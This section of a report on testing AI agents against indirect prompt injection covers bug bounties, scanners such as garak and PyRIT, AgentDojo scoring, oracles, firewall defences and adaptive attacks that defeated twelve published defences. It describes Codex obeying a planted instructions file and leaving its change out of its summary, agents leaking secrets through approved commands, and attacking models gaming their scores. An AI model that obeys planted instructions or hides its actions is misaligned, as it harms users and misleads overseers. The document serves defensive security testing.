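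Experts who agree on the facts of an attack can still disagree on how to rate it. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes an attack on OpenAI's coding agent Codex in which a malicious software library wrote a file of project instructions. Codex trusted the file, added a five-minute delay to the user's program and left the change out of its summary. OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk, since anyone who can plant a malicious library can already run code. NVIDIA concedes that point but considers the redirected agent a new dimension of the problem. They disagree about what the attacker gains from the injection. That question hardly arises for the mail assistant, because a stranger who can only send mail starts with no access.

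After the repair, the testers repeat the original attack. If it fails in 29 out of 29 attempts, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that this wording works less than about one time in ten. Other wordings may work more often.

Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) shows why a retest has to go beyond the original attack. Elad Meged, who builds automated penetration-testing agents at Novee Security, tested the agents that three AI companies ran on their own code repositories. In the attack the article describes, a stranger submits a bug report with a proposed code change. The agent takes shell commands from the report, gets them approved and posts the output publicly. Anthropic's agent disclosed secrets this way. Anthropic fixed each flaw Meged reported, but each fix also showed him which commands the company now treated as safe, and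 so where to look next. In the last round he recovered secrets without any connection to an outside server.

According to Meged, approving a harmless-looking command and publishing its output were each reasonable alone, but together they caused the leak. A retest that checks only whether the agent still approves the original command would miss this. Testers also have to follow the data to every place where it can leave.

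### Who tests which layer

The company that trains a model usually tests it before anyone builds a mail assistant on it. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such tests for Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download. Reflection ran the model in its own harness, Mirror, the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. The tasks came from two existing sets of simulated workplaces. Each attack was a single fixed message, planted in a tool's output, that posed as the user. The attacks succeeded in 3.1 per cent of 949 runs on one set and 3.6 per cent of 560 runs on the other. These rates fell to 0.3 and 0 per cent when Mirror's developer prompt included a short policy telling the model to ignore instructions in tool output.

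A vendor who builds a mail assistant on Beam can't assume the lower figures apply to it. The policy is part of Mirror, so a vendor with different software has to add the policy and test again. Mirror also cut tool outputs to 2,000 characters in these tests, while a mail assistant may read much longer messages. Reflection limits its claim to one fixed attack in Mirror.

Reflection also hired Gray Swan, a company that runs AI red-teaming competitions, to attack Beam with an automated attacker. For the injection tests, Gray Swan chose only places that any attacker could reach and that could hold text of any length, and it set goals the model could complete in one turn. These conditions are sensible for comparing models, but they exclude attacks through short fields, such as the location in a calendar invitation, and delayed attacks, such as a memory note that takes effect a week later. Outside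 experts spent another 1,500 hours attacking Beam by hand on topics such as weapons, self-harm and privacy. Their topics did not include prompt injection, so the longest human effort tested what a user could get out of the model.

The vendor is responsible for the product around the model, including the system prompt, the tools, the permissions and the display of replies. cirosec tests at this level and explicitly leaves the underlying model to others. The customer then connects the assistant to its own document stores and databases and decides who can write to them. Kroll describes a retailer that hired another firm to build a chatbot linked to its customer records and wanted the whole arrangement tested before launch. Without such a test, some combinations can go untested even if each party does its own work properly.

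| Combination | Why each party may miss it |
|---|---|
| A stranger's complaint form fills a customer database that the mail assistant reads through the customer's own connector | The developer used simulated tools, the vendor tested without this connector, and the customer checked only that the right records came back |
| The model writes an image address that becomes an exit path when the product displays it | The developer's tests looked at tool calls and not at the vendor's display, and the vendor trusted the model's text |
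| The vendor replaces the model a month after the customer's test | The developer tested the new model without the vendor's prompt and tools, and the customer's report still describes the old one |
| An employee builds an agent from the vendor's components and gives it too many permissions | The vendor regards the design as the customer's affair, and the customer's security team may not know that the agent exists |

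The customer is best placed to test most of these combinations, but often needs permission. A hosted assistant runs on the vendor's machines, and a connector may lead to a fourth company's service. If the contract doesn't allow such attacks, the customer can test only a copy with simulated services, and so has the same problem as the developer.

### What bug bounties pay for

Bug bounties could fill some of these gaps because outsiders are not bound by the way companies divide up the work, but the bounty rules impose similar divisions. OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March. Its rules list attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a victim's agent, and ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program* adds that researchers may use only their own test accounts as victims. Google started a separate reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025.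 OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* cites two of the programme's examples, an injected prompt that unlocks a door through Google Home and one that sends an attacker a summary of someone's mail. Briefly's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists further harms and the exclusions. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer assistant, while a separate Microsoft programme covered the office version for one month.

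| Programme | Indirect injection in scope | Proof required | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Text that makes a victim's agent act harmfully or leak sensitive data | The attack works at least half the time | Jailbreaks, and policy bypasses without demonstrable harm |
| Google, AI reward programme | Unauthorised actions, data leaks and lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment | A security effect, such as an unlocked door or a leaked mailbox | Jailbreaks, injections that affect only content, alignment problems |
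| Microsoft, consumer Copilot | Injection with a security effect on someone other than the attacker | The flaw is at least of moderate severity and works on the latest version | Leaks of the system prompt, flaws in OpenAI's model, attacks that need extensive or unlikely user actions |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 17 February to 18 March 2026 | As above, for participants in one hacking event | The flaw is important or critical and works on the latest version | Leaks of the system prompt, and badly designed agents built by users |

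Help Net Security reports that Anthropic paid Meged in every round. An injection that leaks secrets can therefore earn a reward from Anthropic too. The payments do not show what minimum harm or success rate Anthropic requires.

OpenAI's 50 per cent rule gives its staff attacks they can reproduce, but it also excludes attacks that would be useful to a criminal. An injected email that works three times in ten does not meet the rule, yet an attacker who sends ten such emails, with independent results, has a 97 per cent chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. Microsoft sets no such percentage and asks researchers for the conversation identifier, which helps its staff find the exchange even if the attack fails the next time.

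Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, about an earlier version of its programme, explains that jailbreaks were excluded because they usually affect only the user's own session and because it is hard to decide whether two of them are the same flaw when only the first reporter is paid. Duplicates are also hard to identify in indirect injection, since two researchers may exploit the same weakness with quite different wording. Microsoft's rules deal with this partly by excluding patterns for which the company is already working on a broad fix.

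Reward size also influences what outsiders look for. Google pays a base reward of up to $20,000 for an unauthorised action in its main products and up to $15,000 for a leak of sensitive data, according to Particle News' *Google launches dedicated AI bug bounty with rewards up to $30,000*. In its consumer Copilot programme, Microsoft pays up to $8,000 for manipulating the model's responses, $12,000 for disclosing information and $30,000 for injecting code. A report that qualifies for several awards receives only the highest. A researcher who has made Copilot follow a planted instruction therefore has good reason to continue until the attack runs code, and much less reason to report an attack that falsifies a summary.

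Meged considers the payments right and says that Anthropic treated him well, but he objects to paying for each bypass separately. He argues that when the same researcher keeps breaking the same part of a design, a reward for each finding suggests that the company has closed the matter, even though the underlying exposure remains. Google described its fix for a related flaw in its coding tool as an update to the trust model, and Meged prefers that description. The flaw was part of an advisory with the maximum severity score of 10.0.

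Gray Swan's public bounty of 2026 asks outsiders to attack several companies' agents in one contest. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November, describes it as a three-week challenge with large prizes for indirect prompt injection against production agent harnesses, the software that companies ship. The bounty follows a research competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed. Reflection, a co-sponsor, calls it the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far, but its report gives no results. Attacks on shipped software can expose flaws in approval rules that a simulated harness lacks. A customer's private connectors would still need separate testing.

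### How often testers find such flaws, and how fast vendors fix them

Most published figures come from firms that sell the tests. Kroll completed more than 100 assessments with generative AI components in 2025 and says it "frequently" found prompt injection, but gives no number. cirosec uses similar wording, and Quarkslab and Mandiant each describe a single case. All four have a commercial reason to publish striking findings, and clients who pay for a test may differ from companies that never order one. The cases are good evidence that particular attack chains work, but they don't show what share of mail assistants contain one.

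Bounties for flaws in Google's AI products total more than $430,000, according to Briefly, but that figure doesn't show how many flaws there were or how many involved a stranger's text. Outsiders reported a well-known flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025 and published it that June, after Microsoft had dealt with it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), so the repair took at most about five months. Calculating rates would require testing firms to publish how many features they tested through each entry point, how many yielded a serious finding, and how many of those findings were gone at the retest.

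## Automated scanners, fixed test sets and code analysis

Software can send far more attacks than testers working by hand. Scanners attack a finished product, while fixed test sets run attacks in a simulated workplace. Code analysis looks for paths by which text from an untrusted source could reach a function that can do damage. Every automated method needs a test oracle, the rule or judge that decides whether an attack succeeded, and a poor oracle can make the results of an otherwise careful test unreliable.

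### How a scanner probes a model

garak is a free scanner maintained by Nvidia. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, modelled it on Nmap, a tool that sends packets to the machines on a network and analyses what comes back. A run goes as follows.

1. The tester chooses a target, which can be a model, a web interface or any Python function that takes text and returns text.
2. A probe, a small program written for one kind of weakness, supplies the attack prompts. One run can send thousands of them.
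3. Optional modules called buffs vary the prompts, for example by paraphrasing or encoding them.
4. garak sends each prompt and records the reply.
5. A detector scores the reply. Some detectors search for fixed words, and others are classifiers trained to recognise a type of output, such as toxic text.
6. garak writes a log of all attempts, a second log of the successful ones and a summary. The summary can group the results under OWASP's headings or those of another catalogue, and the choice changes which problems look most concentrated.

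Detectors differ a good deal in quality. One checks the reply against an outside fact: whether a software package the model recommended exists in a public repository. The detector for a well-known family of jailbreaks searches the reply for phrases such as "successfully jailbroken", so it misses replies that comply without using one. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and added the trained classifiers partly because of it.

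For indirect injection, garak has a group of probes called latent injection. According to the garak documentation as of May 2026, each probe fills in a template that starts with an ordinary request, such as to summarise a text, followed by a document that contains the injected instruction. The documents include CVs, legal passages, company reports and facts about the Eiffel Tower. The instruction is meant to make the model output a chosen string, such as the false statement that the tower has been sold to Italy, and the detector searches for that string.

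The template produces a single prompt, which is a reasonable way to test a bare model. But if a tester points garak at the mail assistant's chat box, the "document" arrives as the user's own text, without passing through the spam filter, the mailbox search or the code that labels tool output. As with Bing Chat's early safeguard, the result may not apply to other channels.

A tester can work around this because garak accepts any Python function as a target. The tester would have to write a function that extracts the document from each prompt, sends it to the test mailbox as an email, waits for delivery, asks the assistant for a summary and returns the reply. The detector still checks only what the function returns, so if the assistant also forwards the contracts without mentioning it, the scan does not record the forwarding. Derczynski and colleagues say that garak does not cover faults in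 the wider system, such as code execution or weak access controls, and recommend combining it with other security tools.

### Planting content outside the chat box

Microsoft's AI red team built PyRIT, a free toolkit for writing attacks. *PyRIT* (2024) reports that the team has used it in more than 100 operations, including tests of Microsoft's Copilot products. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* lists the toolkit's main parts as targets, collections of prompts, orchestrators that carry out an attack over one or more turns, scoring engines and a memory of past results. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), the team lists the ability to repeat attempts as one benefit of automation.

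PyRIT can place an attack in content such as a web page or file instead of the prompt. In Microsoft's example *Cross-domain Prompt Injection Attack (XPIA) via a website* (XPIA is Microsoft's term for indirect prompt injection), the toolkit uploads a web page with hidden instructions to cloud storage and then asks an agent to summarise it. Microsoft's *Cross-domain Prompt Injection (XPIA) Workflow* uses an uploaded file and suggests substituting an email or a CV. Kutal (2025) did this with a CV in a demonstration recruitment system that searched a collection of CVs and used GPT-4o to match them to job descriptions. The manipulated CV led the system to favour its candidate.

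Another Microsoft test, described in *XPIA*, plants content in a document store, inbox or file system, then waits until the content is ready before prompting the agent to read it. Many document stores need time to index a new file, so a test that prompts the agent too early records a pass even though the model never received the attack.

Other tools fall in between. With the plugin described in Promptfoo's *Indirect Prompt Injection*, the tester names the variable in the prompt template that holds untrusted data, and the tool puts its attacks there. In *Spikee*, Capitella tests a webmail summary feature much like the mail assistant, using a standard web-testing tool to send attacks written for that feature.

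| Tool | Where it puts the attack | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| garak's latent injection probes | Inside a document in a single prompt | Whether the assistant treats mail and files differently from typed text |
| Promptfoo's plugin | In the prompt variable that the tester names | Whether a stranger can fill that variable, and whether other variables are safe |
| PyRIT's XPIA workflow | In an uploaded file or web page | Channels for which nobody has written an upload step |
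| Microsoft's XPIA test | In a document store, inbox or file system | Whether an outsider could have put the content there |

### AgentDojo

With a fixed test set, testers don't have to build the test environments themselves. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, with 74 tools for the agent to use in them. CAISI later used these four environments for its attacks. In a typical office case, the user asks the agent to count today's appointments, and the attacker tries to make it send a security code to an outside address.

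1. The software loads invented mail, appointments and files. Some of these records contain placeholders for attack text.
2. Each user task comes with a correct sequence of tool calls. The test uses it to find placeholders that the agent will read while doing the task, and fills them with the attack.
3. The agent decides which tools to call. One of them returns the record with the attacker's instruction.
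4. When the agent has finished, a utility function checks the answer and the changes in the environment to decide whether it completed the user's task.
5. A separate security function checks whether the attacker's goal was met.

An agent can therefore count the appointments correctly and still send the security code. Debenedetti and colleagues report three figures:

benign utility = user tasks solved without an attack ÷ all user tasks

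utility under attack = cases in which the agent solves the user's task with no harmful side effect ÷ all cases

targeted attack success rate = cases in which the attacker's goal is met ÷ all cases

Without the first two, an agent that refused to open any mail would look perfect. The original version has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing each task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 cases (40 × 6 in the office, 21 × 5 in Slack, 20 × 7 in travel and 16 × 9 in banking). Later papers use 949 cases. Eight more goals in the office would account exactly for the difference (40 × 8 = 320). Readers comparing two results should check that both used the same version.

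A low attack success rate can have several causes. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable models of 2024 were often easier to attack, because weaker ones failed to complete the attacker's task even after accepting it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo allows for this by also running each attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If the agent can't do the task when the user asks for it, its failure under attack is little evidence of security. Scoring can also hide harm. In one travel case, the attacker asked GPT-4o both to book an expensive hotel and to mail out personal details. The model often did one of the two, which would have harmed the user, but the success rate was 0 per cent because the attack counted as successful only if it did both.

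The wording of a stored attack also affects its success rate. An attack that called GPT-4o "the model" succeeded 45.8 per cent of the time, but only 23.7 per cent when the same text addressed it as Claude, a competitor's model. Someone who reuses old attack texts on a new model without changing the name may therefore wrongly conclude that the new model is more resistant.

Scoring usefulness separately also shows when a defence depends on the choice of tasks. One simple defence limited the model to the tools it had chosen for the user's request before reading any outside content. This lowered the attack success rate to 7.5 per cent, largely because many user tasks only involved reading, while the attack needed to send or change something. In 17 per cent of cases, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack. The Lisbon request would be one of those cases, since the mail assistant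 needs the sending tool to answer people for the user.

InjecAgent, a simpler test set from the same year, gives the model a prepared tool result that already contains the attack. The test takes little compute because the model does not have to plan or find anything. However, the test does not measure how useful the model is, so a model that ignored every tool result would get an excellent score.

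Researchers still use AgentDojo to test newer models. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports tests of 13 models from six providers in all four AgentDojo environments. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, to zero. This makes runs easier to repeat, but a product may use a higher temperature, and an attack that fails at zero can sometimes succeed there.

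### Tracing a stranger's text through the code

Code analysis can find a dangerous data path before anyone has written an attack that uses it. In taint analysis, an established method for ordinary software, the analyst marks data from an untrusted source as tainted and follows it through the program. A sink is a function that could do damage with tainted data, for example by running it as a command. The analysis reports a possible flaw wherever tainted data reaches a sink without a sufficient check.

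In the mail assistant, the function that fetches messages is a source and the one that runs short programs is a sink. The model sits between them, and you can't tell from its code how the words of an email become the words of a tool call. A cautious analyst therefore treats all of the model's output as tainted if any of its input is. The route then looks like this:

1. The fetching function returns the sender's text, which the analysis marks as tainted.
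2. The software appends the text to the context, so the context is tainted as well.
3. The model produces a tool call containing a program. Under the cautious rule, this call is tainted.
4. The software extracts the program from the call and passes it to the function that runs it.
5. The analysis looks for a check or a restriction between steps 3 and 4, such as a list of permitted operations or an isolated machine. If it finds none, it reports the route.

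This rule produces many reports because almost every argument to an agent's tools comes from the model. A report also doesn't prove that an email could make the model write a harmful program. Testers can check this by fuzzing the route, which means feeding the running software many varied inputs and watching what happens. A greybox fuzzer also observes some of what happens inside the program, such as which functions ran. If one email makes the assistant call the right tool with a harmless argument, the fuzzer can keep that email and vary it instead of starting again with an unrelated one.

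Researchers have applied these ideas to progressively longer routes. LLMSmith (2024) looks for flaws that let an outsider run code through an application with a built-in language model. AgentFuzz (2025) automatically searches agents for routes from source to sink. *ChainFuzzer* (2026), which cites both, examines agents with several tools. A later revision of *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes ChainFuzzer as a greybox method that finds and reproduces unsafe flows across whole workflows.

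Longer workflows need their own tests because two tools that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. Suppose one of the mail assistant's tools saves an attachment under the name the sender gave it, and another later builds a command from the names of saved files. Testing the first tool alone turns up only an oddly named file, which does no harm by itself, and testing the second with ordinary file names turns up nothing. An attacker who puts a command in an attachment's name needs the first tool to save the file and the second to run the command.

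Reading the code can sometimes reveal a flaw that a scanner finds only by luck. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* uses a deliberately vulnerable chat application with tools for weather, documents and mail. Ordinary users may only use the weather tool, but the application enforces this only by telling the model each user's role and relying on the model to refuse requests for the other tools. The scanner had to find a prompt that got past the model's refusals, and most of its attempts failed, whereas anyone reading the code can see that the document tool never checks who the user is.

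The method works less well for harms that use the assistant's normal functions. An analyst could list the function that sends mail as a sink, but every legitimate reply would follow the same route as the stolen contracts. To tell legitimate replies from theft, the analysis needs a rule about who may receive which files. A false summary reaches no dangerous function, so the analysis has no sink to flag. Customers of a hosted assistant usually can't use the method because they don't have the source code.

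### Deciding whether an attack worked

In fuzzing, the oracle can be simple because it only has to check whether a marked piece of text reaches the dangerous function. Most other tests rely on a planted secret (a canary), a matching tool call or a second model as judge.

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test with planted secrets. A simulated mail agent gets a conversation history containing invented private details, such as a passport number. The user then asks for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker wrote to make the agent send those details out. A search for the exact number can miss the leak if the agent spells the number out in words or encodes it, and it cannot detect that the agent deleted a message.

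A chosen phrase, like the one in garak's latent injection probes, works in the same way and can also cause false alarms. If a careful assistant warns the user that the document contains a suspicious request to say that the tower has been sold, a plain text search finds the phrase in the warning and counts it as a successful attack. Some of garak's probes try to make the model output an image address, but the reply alone doesn't show whether the mail client would fetch the image.

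AgentDojo's security functions compare the agent's actions, or the resulting state of the environment, with the attacker's goal. They can therefore detect a sent email regardless of how the agent describes it. But each function checks only for the goal it was written for, so the half-successful attack in the travel agency counted as a failure. The functions also can't detect that a summary leaves out a cancellation unless somebody has written a check for that omission.

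A judging model can recognise a paraphrased secret or a misleading summary, provided it also has the original message. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using one because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. Judges can also make more ordinary mistakes. In NVISO's first run, the judge passed 93.33 per cent of the test cases, but a person then found one successful attack it had missed, which lowered the pass rate to 86.66 per cent. A drop of that size from one case implies a set of only about 15 cases.

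The judge also relied on an unverified claim in one of NVISO's detected attacks. The chat application reported opening a confidential spreadsheet and described its contents, and the judge counted this as evidence that the application had retrieved the file without permission. A language model can invent the contents of a file it has never opened, so only the log of tool calls could show whether the retrieval happened.

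Jannawar checked a judging model against two security professionals on 91 sampled records. The model and the professionals agreed on 94.5 per cent, and none of the disagreements were over whether an attack had succeeded or failed. This supports using a judging model on a prompt library of that kind, where most of the evidence is in the reply, but doesn't show how well one would assess the mail assistant, whose worst actions may not appear in the reply.

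| Harm | Planted secret | Tool call or changed state | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | Finds an exact copy, but may miss a paraphrase or encoding | Finds a mail to the attacker, but misses an image address that the log leaves out | Can recognise a paraphrase in text it receives |
| Unwanted action | Misses a deletion | Finds it if the test checks for that deletion | Misses it if the judge sees only the reply |
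| Code execution | Finds it only if the program outputs the secret | Finds it if the software logs programs it runs | May mistake a claim for an action |
| False answer | Finds only a phrase chosen in advance | Usually misses it | Can find it with the original message for comparison |
| Lasting instruction | Misses it until the secret appears in a later session | Finds the new note in memory | Misses it unless the judge also sees the memory |

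Testers of the mail assistant would do best to save its outgoing mail, tool log and memory after every attempt. A program can search these for planted secrets and forbidden actions. A person or a judging model can then compare the summaries with the original messages. If the testers later find a fault in their oracle, they can rescore the saved attempts without rerunning the attacks.

### A simple defence with almost perfect scores

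Faulty scoring can make a whole field misjudge its progress. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a defence that places two "firewalls", each a language model with a short prompt, between an agent and its tools. It needs no retraining or task-specific rules. The Minimizer strips outgoing tool calls of information that the user's task does not require. The Sanitizer receives the user's request and every tool result, and rewrites each result before the agent reads it to remove any instructions that seem unrelated to the request.

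With GPT-4o, the Sanitizer alone achieved the following results.

| Test set | Attack success without defence | With the Sanitizer | Usefulness under attack, without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0% | 50.0% and 69.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.8% | 16.3% | 68.8% and 63.4% |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 8.3% | 0.3% | Not measured |
| τ-bench, with added data-stealing attacks | 56.1% | 0% | 47.4% and 63.9% |

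Bhagwatkar and colleagues report a 16.3 per cent attack success rate on Agent Security Bench, which contradicts their claim of perfect security on all four sets. They attribute the remaining successes to the scoring, which counts any use of an "attack tool" as a successful attack, including harmless tools whose output the Sanitizer leaves alone. Adding the Minimizer did not improve security on AgentDojo, where the Sanitizer alone already held the attack success rate at zero. Without attacks, the agent solved 58.4 per cent of user tasks with both defences, 74.1 per cent with the Sanitizer alone and 83.0 per cent with neither.

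Near-perfect scores can mean that a defence is strong or that the attacks are weak. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined the test sets and found faults in their attacks and scoring.

In Agent Security Bench, the agent first selects tools for each part of its task. The test then adds the attacker's tool to the selection, even if the agent didn't choose it, and counts the attack as successful if the agent uses it. When the researchers let the agent choose freely from all the tools, including the attacker's, the attack success rate without any defence fell from 73.6 to 9.3 per cent, so most of the apparent vulnerability came from the test's design. The benchmark's measure of usefulness was also flawed. It only checked whether the agent had called certain tools, so one model got a perfect score by calling every tool it had.

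The faults in AgentDojo mainly affected usefulness. In some banking tasks, the attack text replaced the bill the user wanted to pay, so even an agent that ignored the attack could not know what to pay. In a Slack task, the check required the recipient to have exactly one new message, so an agent that sent the right summary and then a second message failed. After the researchers corrected these and similar cases, the undefended agent's usefulness under attack rose from 60.9 to 72.2 per cent.

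The Sanitizer also looks less attractive on the corrected version. It still reduced the success rate of attacks from 34.3 per cent to almost zero, but the agent's usefulness under attack was 72.6 per cent, practically the same as the 72.2 per cent without a defence. Without attacks, the defended agent solved 67.1 per cent of the tasks, compared with 82.0 per cent for the undefended agent. The attack text differed from the one used for the table above, and the figures without attacks varied by several points between runs. Even so, some of the gain in usefulness on the original set may have come from how that set placed and scored its attacks.

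Bhagwatkar and colleagues also criticise the attacks for relying on fixed phrases and conspicuous formatting that a language model can easily recognise. When they added disguised attacks and attacks revised in response to the defence, 30 per cent succeeded against the Sanitizer in AgentDojo's Slack environment. They recommend that future security evaluations use their corrected AgentDojo with stronger attacks instead of InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench.

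Their results support the call for better test sets more than the idea that a firewall is enough. None of the four sets concentrates on attacks that stay within the user's task, which a filter for unrelated instructions seems least likely to remove. For example, if the user asks the mail assistant for a hotel in Lisbon, a message promoting a particular hotel is closely related to the request. Debenedetti and colleagues had already identified a similar case, a hotel listing that makes the model always recommend that hotel, as a problem even for defences that isolate the agent from untrusted text.

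### Running the same attacks after every change

Fixed attacks are still useful for regression testing, which checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. The personal notes in idvorkin-ai-tools' *Garak* recommend running the same garak probes on every new release of a model and comparing the scores. The mail assistant's vendor could rerun them whenever it replaces the model, edits the system prompt or adds a tool. If an attack email that had failed for six months makes the assistant send contracts again, the vendor has good reason to stop the release, even if the attack is old and widely known.

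Derczynski and colleagues reject using garak's results as a benchmark because testers adapt each run to their product, and the same output can be a failure in one product and acceptable in another. They also warn that public prompts become less useful as developers fix those particular cases or the prompts end up in training data. These objections apply mainly to ranking different products or calling one secure. They apply less to regression tests, which compare a product with its own earlier version under the same policy.

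The comparison only works if the rest of the test stays the same. A new version of the scanner may contain different prompts or detectors, and correcting a scoring rule in AgentDojo raised the usefulness score by 11 percentage points. The vendor should therefore run the old and new assistants through the same version of the test, several times each. It should also add every attack that penetration testers or bounty hunters report, and deliver each one through its original channel. If an attack arrived in a calendar invitation, repeating it only in the chat box could miss a fault in the code that handles invitations.

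A steady score still doesn't show that a system can resist attacks outside the set. In Jannawar's experiments, hardened targets that had resisted the whole prompt library failed against attacks that a program had rewritten over three to five rounds.

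## Attackers that adapt to the defence

An adaptive attack is one the attacker revises in response to the defence's behaviour or design. The rewriting program in Jannawar's experiments revised its attacks this way, as does a penetration tester who rewords a failed attempt. A fixed test set can't adapt, because its writers finished the attacks before they knew which defence they would be testing.

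### Propose, score, select, update

Most adaptive attacks repeat the same four steps, according to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Against the mail assistant, the loop could run like this:

1. The attacker proposes several emails that try to make the assistant send out a contract.
2. The assistant processes each email, and the attacker scores the result.
3. The attacker selects the emails that came closest.
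4. The attacker updates the approach in the light of the scores and writes the next batch.

Scoring each attempt is the hard part. If the attacker learns only whether the contract arrived, all failures look alike and the search is little better than guessing. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a second language model read the target's output after each attempt, comment on it and score it from 1 to 10. An email that makes the assistant open the contract without sending it can then score higher than one that has no effect.

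The loop can stall, as it did when *RAISED* (2026) tested its defence for agents with an existing optimiser. The score stayed at zero for most combinations of model and defence, so the optimiser had nothing to learn from. The paper states that a failed optimisation run is no evidence of robustness against adaptive attacks, and it limits its claims to fixed ones. A tester who gets the same result can run the same attacker against the product with the defence switched off. If the attacker fails there too, the zero score is little evidence that the defence works.

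| Method | What it contributes | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient methods | Calculate which changes of token would make the wanted output more likely | The model's weights |
| Reinforcement learning | Trains an attacking model on its own successes and failures | Many queries and a score for each, sometimes including the target's token probabilities |
| Search | Has a language model rewrite the best earlier attempts | Many queries and a view of the output |
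| Human testers | Work out why an attempt failed and think of a different approach | A way to submit text and see what happens |

Gradient methods need the most access and are the least reliable of the four. The best-known one takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to find a string of only 20 tokens. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) assumes an attacker who has the complete weights and full details of the surrounding software. That is realistic if a product runs on a model anyone can download. It is not an option for a closed model, so *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* used a gradient attack only on the open models Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, and attacked GPT-5 with queries alone.

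Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, which had five tries per session and 32 sessions for each case. Training adjusted the model's weights to favour attempts that scored well. They also gave it the methods section of the paper describing the defence. Against one defence, it failed almost completely at first, then found a few partial successes and quickly refined them into an attack that worked. They also used a search method in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its weights fixed, read a selection of earlier attempts with their scores and rewrote them, with a limit of 800 queries per case.

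### Twelve defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions released their study, since published at USENIX Security 2026. They attacked twelve defences, two against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injection. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack methods they thought most likely to work.

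| How the defence works | Defence | Success of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds or rearranges text in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO (jailbreaks) | 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
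| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Relies on a check the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the defence |

Of the two simple prompting defences, Spotlighting uses special markers to set trusted text apart, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. Nasr and colleagues measured attack success rates as low as 1 per cent with AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but above 95 per cent when they searched for attacks that beat these defences.

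The contrast is a little weaker in the detailed results. The 1 per cent comes from Spotlighting on top of MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injection. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack got past Spotlighting in 28 per cent of cases. The search reached 99 per cent with either model. GPT-5 Mini was more resistant. The fixed attack never worked against it, and the search reached 47 per cent against Spotlighting, 69 per cent against Prompt Sandwiching and 75 per cent with neither. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the two defences add nothing to an undefended model, which fits the other models better than GPT-5 Mini. They believe a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well, but didn't test this. All these figures come from 80 cases in three of AgentDojo's four environments.

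PIGuard had a better result, but with it in place Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39 per cent of user tasks, compared with 74 per cent without it. The search also received each detector's verdict and confidence score, which helped it against the filters but would not be visible to a stranger sending mail.

MELON is the clearest example of a defence that depends on secrecy. It runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the tool results. If the same tool call appears in both runs, the call must have come from the tool results, and MELON flags it. The search, which had no information about the second run, beat MELON 76 per cent of the time on Llama 3.3 70B. When the researchers described the second run to the attacking model, it soon wrote instructions that applied only if the task was not a summary, and its success rate rose to 95 per cent.

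More than 500 people took part in the human half of the study, a contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls but didn't know that a defence might be in place. Both people and the search attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each of these, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. The comparison favours the human group, since up to several hundred people attempted each scenario and the search had one run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the search. Most submissions failed, and fewer than 1 in 100 got past Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini.

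The attacking models also learned to exploit the scoring. Against StruQ, one of them repeated a string many times, which made the target likely to echo it. This earned a high score but did not test the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

### People, models and coding assistants as attackers

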